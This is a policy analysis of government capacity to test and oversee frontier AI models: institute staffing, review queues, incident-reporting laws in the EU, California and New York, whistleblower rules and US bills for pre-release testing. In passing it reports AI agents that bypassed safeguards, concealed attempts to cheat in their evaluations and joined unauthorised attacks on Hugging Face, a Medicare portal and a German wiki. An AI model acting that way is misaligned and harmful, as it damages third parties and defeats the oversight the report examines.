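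Britain also had upheaval. In July, Andy Burnham's new government abolished the science department to which UK AISI belonged. Computer Weekly reported a warning from Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, that such a reorganisation takes a year and that "12 months is an eternity in AI". The institute's leadership changed too. It had an interim director in June, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By 30 November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors. The institute still published its Zero Energy results on 1 December and secured a large increase in funding, so the disruption has done little visible damage so far.

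### How many reviews would overlap

Some proposals for testing before release include a 30-day review. If a government had reviewed every frontier model released in September 2026, it would have had at least five 30-day reviews to carry out, counting one for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had only restricted access at first.

| Model | Release | 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 3 September to 2 October |
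| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 22 September to 21 October |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 22 September to 21 October |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 22 September to 21 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 September to 29 October |

Four reviews would have overlapped from 22 September, and all five from 30 September to 2 October. If the reviews took place before release, the dates would be a month earlier but the overlap would be the same. The count is low because it leaves out open models, cheaper variants and the restricted Mythos 5.1.

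If each review needed eight full-time specialists (again a guess), five reviews would need 40, slightly more than the EU AI Office's whole AI safety team. UK AISI could cover them with less than half of its technical staff, though some of the rest would have to keep building new tests.

An agency with staff for only two reviews at a time would have a queue. It would start reviewing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, on 22 September, one of the three models released that day. The other two would wait until 3 October and 22 October, and Gemini 4 Argon until 2 November. Argon's review would end on 1 December, 33 days later than if it had started at once. In the earlier example of the cyberattack model, a government with powers already in law finished 40 days early, and a 33-day queue would reduce that margin to a week. If five new models kept arriving each month, the backlog would grow by three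 a month.

September may have been an unusually busy month, and not every model needs a full review. If GPT-6 Sol and Luna are similar to Astra, testers could reuse much of their work. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would leave fewer models to review, but deciding quickly which ones to skip also requires expertise.

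Automation helps with part of the job, since tests are cheap to run and can run in parallel. But people still have to check and interpret the results, so more computing power would not remove the need for staff.

### What governments know that companies don't

Governments know more than AI companies about some risks. Egan and colleagues argue that AI companies lack both national security expertise and a commercial incentive to manage risks in the national interest. Government laboratories led the development of nuclear weapons, and much of the relevant knowledge is therefore still secret. Intelligence agencies may also know what is holding a hostile group back. If the group already has the materials and lacks only one technique, a model that teaches that technique is much more dangerous than its average score on a chemistry test would suggest.

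Getting this knowledge to the people who test models is difficult. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, from June 2025, reports that CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations and work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. A question that depends on secret information therefore involves at least one other agency, which may slow the interpretation step. Britain has brought this knowledge closer to its testers by recruiting people with intelligence backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

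Secret knowledge is most useful against people who misuse AI. It gives governments no comparable advantage in dealing with loss of control or the acceleration of AI research.

Government testers have also found vulnerabilities that developers missed. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several that UK AISI found. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The developers' documents are better evidence, because the minister was praising his own department's work. The developers might want to flatter a government partner, but admitting to specific flaws could embarrass them.

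The same two documents list no vulnerabilities from CAISI. Its staff might have found fewer, or reported them privately. They probably don't lack the skill, since both companies credited CAISI with finding weaknesses in September 2025.

### How UK AISI recruited from the leading laboratories

UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leung led OpenAI's governance team. The institute hired people like them by changing the usual civil service rules on pay and selection.

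The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert closing on 30 September 2026, divides each salary into a base and a "technical allowance". At the most junior of the five levels, the base is £39,850 and the allowance at least £25,150. At the most senior, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base only, so at the most senior level it is about £21,600, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full salary.

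If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum salary, their pay and pension contributions would cost about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of the institute's £66 million budget. The institute could probably afford to pay its best people more. The limit on salaries seems to come more from what the government is willing to pay an official than from the budget.

Hiring speed was a separate problem. AI companies often take a candidate from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, which takes longer, but it lets the Commission approve exceptions. From 2024, the Commission and the institute tried "class approvals", which grant exceptions in advance for a type of role instead of for one person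 at a time. These let the institute hire a small number of people quickly, provided it interviewed them several times and the Commission could monitor the results. The Commission later raised the number and offered the scheme to other parts of government.

The advert also lists benefits that a company might not offer. Staff get pre-release access to models from several developers, while a company's employees would mostly see its own. They can publish, have no product to ship, and work close to the Prime Minister's office. The institute may be able to hire people of any nationality for some roles, which matters in a field with so few experts. For a researcher who already worries about AI risk, these benefits could make up for a large cut in pay. They probably won't attract everyone, and they would be worth much less if the institute lost its early access to models again.

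### What the staffing remedies cost

Special pay scales are the simplest remedy. They cost far less than a late response to a catastrophe would, but they can cause resentment. An engineer elsewhere in the civil service may reasonably ask why a colleague with the same base salary earns twice as much. The scales also need regular revision, because AI companies can raise their offers at any time.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty", short periods in government before they return to the private sector. UK AISI already takes some staff on secondment from other employers. People who have just left a frontier company bring current knowledge, but they soon leave. If a team of 40 served two-year tours, it would have to replace 20 people a year. If each new arrival took three months to become useful, the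 team would lose five person-years of work annually, an eighth of its capacity.

Staff on short appointments may also have to judge a past or future employer. Agencies can bar staff from working on a former employer's models, but so few companies are at the frontier that this can keep them from much of the work. Under such a rule, a specialist from OpenAI could not have worked on three of the five September models. Excluding people with industry backgrounds altogether, as the White House reportedly did with Burns, would rule out much of the available talent.

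Outside contractors can start sooner than new staff, and a government does not have to fit them into its pay scales. But a testing firm that also hopes to work for developers has a reason not to upset them, and the same problem arises with private auditors. An agency without its own experts also can't tell whether a contractor has done the job well. Contractors can therefore add capacity to an agency that has some expertise, but they are a poor substitute for that expertise.

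Companies also give governments money and services directly. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The sum is about 8% of the institute's annual budget and does not fund the testing of OpenAI's models, so the conflict of interest is probably small.

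The UK's new biosecurity programme relies much more on industry. The government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million into disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than face value but could save the government a lot of money. But if the lab builds its methods around those models, it may find it awkward to recommend restricting them and expensive to replace them when the credits run out.

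## Laws that require companies to report danger

Even skilled officials can't interpret evidence that a company keeps to itself. The European Union, California and New York have therefore passed laws that require developers to disclose some of what they know about their models. How much these laws help depends on which models they cover and what companies must report.

### Compute thresholds

All three laws identify the most capable models by how much computation was used to train them. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model is one "with systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses 10^26.

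A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. Training most language models takes about six operations for each weight the model uses on each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes just over 10^25 operations, and a model with a trillion weights and the same text takes just over 10^26. An inspector can check the estimate against the hardware. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that speed. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would pass the European threshold after about three days of training and the Californian one after about 29.

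This makes computation attractive to legislators, because no test can show what a model will be able to do before it exists. Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. According to the Act's recitals, developers can know this before training ends because they have to reserve computing power well in advance. In the earlier example of the cyberattack model, the notice could arrive before the half-trained version solved its first attack task. Officials could then start preparing tests, although the notice would not reveal the danger.

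However, SB 53's threshold counts the computation used to train a model, including the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason, but not the computation the finished model uses to answer. Some of a model's ability now comes from this later computation, because many recent models improve their answers by reasoning at length. GPT-5.5, for example, did better without UK AISI's token limit, although its training was unchanged.

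More efficient training also weakens the thresholds. On either estimate Barnett cites, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations a year later using too little computation to reach the Californian threshold. On the faster estimate, the new model would fall below the European threshold too. A developer can also give a small model some of a large model's skill with little computation, by training it on text the large model has written. The EU Act's recitals count the computation used to generate such text. SB 53 mentions only the original training run and later modifications, so it is less clear whether it counts this computation.

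The wording of the Californian act leaves another gap. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than that amount. A half-trained model may therefore not be a frontier model yet, and the act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving other models.

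European officials have more ways to correct a bad threshold than California's do. The Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users, justifies it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would be hard to apply before training and hard for outsiders to verify, so the department will probably keep some measure of computation.

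### What developers must report, and how fast

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines that start when the provider learns that its model was involved: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

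SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly. It covers deaths or injuries resulting from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The final text of New York's RAISE Act copies this definition almost word for word. The governor first signed the act on 19 December 2025, and an amendment on 27 March 2026 settled the text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

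| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York |
| To whom | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
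| How fast | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Risks from internal use | No separate regular report | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
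| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. California's act gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, although the State Assembly committee's summary of the bill describes the limit as 15 days "of the incident". If nobody notices an incident for two months, the deadline under the act falls two months later than the summary implies. New York's deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to believe reasonably that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off its formal conclusion, though it could still do so by not looking for incidents.

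The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million in Europe for a breach that would bring a fine of at most $1 million in California. Both states' bills originally set higher maximum fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million in late changes to SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act had maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have to report incidents in both states, but the fines apply only to larger ones.

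The reports on internal use come closest to covering the unreleased cyberattack model. SB 53 requires a large developer to send a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". A test of whether a model can attack a company's network may not count as such an assessment if the developer treats it as a test of what outside users might do.

Suppose that it does count. The earlier timetable took 140 days, including 15 for reporting, and ended 40 days before the company published the weights. If the company finishes its tests the day after sending one quarterly summary, the next could be about 90 days away. The total would then be 215 days, and the government would finish 35 days after publication. With an average wait of 45 days, it would finish ten days before publication. These totals assume that the recipient can order the company to stop, which California's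 Office of Emergency Services can't do under SB 53.

Research acceleration would also be hard to track with a quarterly summary. In the earlier example, where each model doubled the pace of research, the summary on day 90 would arrive on the day the next model was ready. Neither state treats research acceleration as a catastrophic risk in itself, so a developer might reasonably leave it out of the summary.

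The public gets even less notice. Large developers in California must publish their safety framework (a plan for managing catastrophic risk) and a report on each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments. But developers can publish the model report on the day of release, so the public may have no time to act before customers have the model.

### Information requests and the qualified alert

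The Commission can formally request information under Article 91 without waiting for a company to report, and first did so in August 2026. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report.

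The August questions were mainly about general practice. The Commission did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their incidents until 6 November, ten weeks later. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report, Virkkunen said the companies had sent incident reports, but these gave the Commission no overall picture, so it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

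Independent experts can also start the process through a scientific panel, created by the AI Act, which may send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to have "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company. It also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the detailed rules. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.

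After an alert, the AI Office informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to reduce the risk, but it doesn't have to do any of these. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it was trained with less compute than the threshold, so the panel partly makes up for the threshold's weaknesses.

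Unlike a company reporting on itself, the panel can use evidence from anywhere, including its members' own research, and needs only grounds for suspicion. Its members include Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field. But they have other jobs, and they get a company's internal information only if the company or the Commission provides it. The panel can ask the Commission to request information for it, but this adds a step.

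It is unclear whether the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission describes a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves. Its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert, but Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one. The panel met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The October meeting took place 85 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Article 90 applied only from 2 August, so the panel could not have issued an alert in the first 17 of those days. It could have issued one in the other 68, but the incident was already public, so the Commission might have learned little from an alert.

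### Whistleblowers

An employee may be willing to report something that the company has decided to keep quiet. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or for reporting activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Those activities need not break any law, which matters because a company could train a very dangerous model while following every rule that applies to it.

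The act also makes retaliation harder to defend in court. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and pass the reports to the company's directors every quarter, leaving out any director the employee accuses.

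The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem while building a coding tool would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The legislature removed contractors from the protection in late changes to the bill, although outside testers may be among the first to see a problem. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. This part of the act does not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper or a foreign government.

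The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. The Directive protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if there is an imminent danger to the public interest or if officials have failed to act. But the information must concern a breach of EU law, so the Directive covers less than California's rule when a model is dangerous but lawful. Its protections also depend on the national laws of member states, which may do little for an engineer dismissed in San Francisco.

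According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, earlier drafts of New York's act protected whistleblowers, but the final version doesn't.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees, former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide in time, go to court for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would cover dangers that break no law, as California does, and contractors, as Europe does, and would fill much of the gap left by New York.

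Whistleblower laws can only shorten the time between an employee learning something and the government learning it. That gap was 29 days in the Medicare case, but California's special whistleblower protection probably wouldn't have applied, because it would be hard to argue that a break-in at a statistics portal was a danger from a catastrophic risk.

### The 2026 incidents under each law

The definitions in new reporting laws leave it uncertain whether companies had to report the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack to the authorities within days.

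The Medicare breach was almost certainly not a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nobody stole a model's weights, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other possible ground is deception, which requires the model to deceive its *own developer* to get around the developer's controls, so breaking into someone else's computer is not enough. The model was also experimental, and OpenAI has not said how much computation went into it, so it may not have been a frontier model.

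The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, considers this a mistake. Pho is right that the clauses on death and large-scale damage don't apply. But a United Nations scientific panel later found that the agents had bypassed safeguards and concealed attempts to cheat in their evaluations (dpa-AFX, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). This behaviour sounds a lot like deception of the developer.

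The deception clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the exclusion might not apply. OpenAI could still have argued that agents mainly trying to raise their test scores did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". But it is hard to imagine stronger evidence of increased risk, before an actual catastrophe, than hundreds of agents joining an unauthorised attack. The company is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

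Neither event clearly caused one of the harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but both look like the cyberattacks that the Code of Practice asks signatories to report within five days. The Code covers a model's whole life cycle, including training. However, the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, and its recitals exempt some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. OpenAI did not intend to release the Medicare model, so it could argue that the duty never applied. Its case would be stronger because the victim was Australian.

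The table shows when reports would have been due if each event had qualified. New York's dates are hypothetical because its act was not yet in force.

| | Medicare: OpenAI knew by 12 August | Hugging Face: OpenAI knew on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Doubtful; 17 August | Probably; 25 July |
| California | Almost certainly not due; 27 August | Arguable; 4 August |
| New York | Almost certainly not due; 15 August | Arguable; 23 July |
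| What happened | Australian government told on 10 September | Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July |

Even the longest of these deadlines would have required a report on the Medicare breach two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to California's government, not Australia's. SB 53 lets the state share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones, but is not required to. None of the three laws clearly requires a developer to tell the victim, who needs the information most urgently.

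A third incident suggests that companies sometimes report more than the narrowest reading of the law requires. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit security flaws in the site. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, though a spokesman would not say when it arrived. The incident caused no deaths or power grid failures, so OpenAI either read the duty broadly or thought it wise to report anyway. If the report arrived after the researchers published, the duty would have given the Commission little information that was not already public.

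OpenAI has since asked California to close part of the testing gap. Its proposal, described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach would probably fit that description. The proposal is also valuable because it requires companies to look for such conduct, whereas a reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives them some reason not to. It would not cover a model that could attack others but had not yet done so.

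On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that go further. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

### Paperwork, readers and trade secrets

Critics of reporting duties worry that companies will produce paperwork that gives officials little insight, and the legal texts partly support them. California's incident report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, but not transcripts or test results. A developer could complete it truthfully without revealing how close a model had come to doing serious harm. Virkkunen's complaint that her officials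 had reports but no overall picture shows that reports can be uninformative even where the regulator has much stronger powers.

The required paperwork is useful partly because it creates enforceable promises. Once a large developer has published a safety framework, failing to follow it is a violation in both states. So is a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test can compare the published plan with what happened. This works well for tests the company promised to run, but it doesn't help with dangers the framework never mentions, and a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The EU's approach is better because the Commission can keep asking questions until it understands a report.

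A related objection is that nobody in government is able to assess the reports. California sends them to an agency that mostly deals with earthquakes, wildfires and floods. A broader definition of an incident would make this problem worse by increasing the number of reports. If OpenAI had to file one for each of the more than 100 organisations it had warned by early October, and a specialist needed two days to assess each report, the work would take one person more than 200 working days, or most of a year. If several developers filed similar numbers, a small team could be busy with minor break-ins while a serious warning waited.

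New York has a partial solution. It charges large developers for the cost of running its office, so it doesn't need to find money for specialists in the state budget, though it still has to persuade them to take the job. Its office can also write rules that require further information, whereas California would need a new act. Some reports are useful even to an office with no specialists. If OpenAI had sent the Medicare warning to a designated contact instead of an address for public tip-offs, a clerk could have forwarded it within minutes. The objection remains largely unanswered for reports about what an unreleased model can do, because those need expert readers.

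Companies also fear that their reports will reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could use. Both states let developers remove sensitive material from published documents if they describe and justify the removal and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws, and California allows only staff with a specific need to know to see the summaries. A collection of such reports would still attract hackers.

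These protections also prevent other developers and potential victims from learning from the reports. Both states try to partly make up for this with annual public reports that combine the incidents and remove the names, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. An annual report is far too slow to warn anyone about a fast-moving danger. Removing the names may not protect the companies very well either, because there are only a handful of large frontier developers. If only one of them reported an incident that year, its competitors could probably guess which.

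## Government testing before release and the power to stop a model

Under the reporting laws in California and New York, a company must tell officials about some dangers but still decides whether to release the model. A government that tests models before release and can refuse permission doesn't depend on the company's decision. In early December 2026, no US statute gave a federal agency this role. The White House had spent much of the year building a voluntary version, and members of Congress had proposed several compulsory ones.

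### From Mythos Preview to the auditor deadline

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and held it back from general release because of its hacking skills. This gave the US government an unusually clear warning, since officials didn't have to discover the danger themselves. The months that followed are a fair test of how quickly a government turns recognition of a risk into policy when the company volunteers the evidence.

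| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | |
| 4 May | Press reports describe White House plans to vet new models | 27 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government access | 29 |
| 12 June | Export controls force Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline | 10 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | 18 |
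| 27 July | Press reports show that developers have a draft testing framework | 27 |
| 10 September | The final framework, complete since August, is still unpublished | 45 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | 19 |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 5 |
| 3 December | The Force and the companies settle dates | 60 |
| 31 December | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | 28 |

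*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes an early plan for a group of executives and officials to work out how the government could see new models first. Security and intelligence agencies might run the reviews, but a bad review would not necessarily stop a release. CAISI already had some access through voluntary agreements, and a developer could stop cooperating without breaking the law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026, five developers had agreements.

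The order of 2 June kept to the voluntary approach, and MeriTalk reports that it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Since those partners get the model before the public does, officials would see it fairly early. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) adds that security agencies had to develop a classified process for deciding which models the framework covers.

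Ten days later the administration imposed export controls on two models already on sale, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off access to them until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Export controls are an awkward way to stop a model because they restrict what foreigners may receive, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to shut everyone out. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the decision, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls after 18 days but reserved the right to reconsider.

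The testing framework took longer. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that developers were commenting on a draft by 27 July, 55 days after the order. CBS News reported on 10 September, 100 days after the order, that officials had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of attack tests would help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass those specific tests. But outside experts can't judge whether a secret framework would catch a dangerous model, or whether officials are following it.

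The accord of 29 September is a single page. In it, the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them and an independent external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also agreed to oversight by a board committee. The accord appears to have no legal force, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the new task force a role in enforcing it. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

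The government was therefore quicker to recognise the risk than to make testing compulsory. The White House had a policy 56 days after the announcement and had used an emergency power after 66, both faster than the 140 days in the earlier example of the cyberattack model. But it soon abandoned the emergency measure, and everything else it adopted was voluntary. On 4 December, 241 days after the announcement, no federal agency had a statutory power to require a test before release. Mythos Preview was also an easy case. If Anthropic had missed the model's hacking skills or kept quiet about them, the White House would have started later.

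### Whether releases already wait for approval

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They don't elaborate, but several events support this claim. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In September the White House asked UK AISI to wait its turn, which suggested that US agencies expect to test every new frontier model first. Companies also have a strong reason to wait if officials ask them to, because they have seen a competitor lose its best models for nearly three weeks.

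There is also evidence that the government lacks the power to stop a model's release. The June order disclaims any preclearance requirement, and the September request concerned which government tested first, not whether the company could release the model. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from late November, describes the federal safeguards as largely voluntary. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress to create a power to block dangerous models, which suggests he did not think the existing arrangement was an adequate substitute.

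Most likely, large American developers show new models to federal agencies before release and would hesitate to defy a request for delay, but have no legal duty to wait for an answer. This informal arrangement can move faster than a statute, but it can also be arbitrary. Anthropic, which the administration had banned from the Pentagon in February, faced export controls, while OpenAI received a request. Their models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody outside government can check, because there was no published standard to compare them with. A company also has little to appeal against when officials have made no formal decision.

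### The bills before Congress

Proposals for compulsory testing predate Mythos Preview. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. By December 2026 members of Congress had made at least five newer proposals for stopping a dangerous model.

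| Bill | Who tests | Who can stop a model | If a review runs late | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Release may go ahead | Not clearly; the review comes before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a Commerce Department licence | The Commerce Secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | There is no general approval to wait for | Yes, as part of the verifiers' assessment |
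| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Release presumably waits | Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary apparently has to act to block release | Yes, with tests before internal deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, before release | The Department of Homeland Security | There is no review | No; it covers systems on offer to others |

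Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, would get a model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. Gottheimer wants the government to do this work because outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. The review would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which suit the NSA's expertise. It would not cover loss of control, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face might concern the reviewers only because of their hacking ability.

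Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations would do most of the checking. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In the July version, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years have to keep a licensed verifier, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A smaller company with a dangerous cyber model might face only a yearly audit. The Commerce Secretary could step in if the risk were imminent, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports, but would first have to learn of the risk.

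Trahan has since rewritten the bill, so far without Obernolte's formal support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The rewritten bill would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

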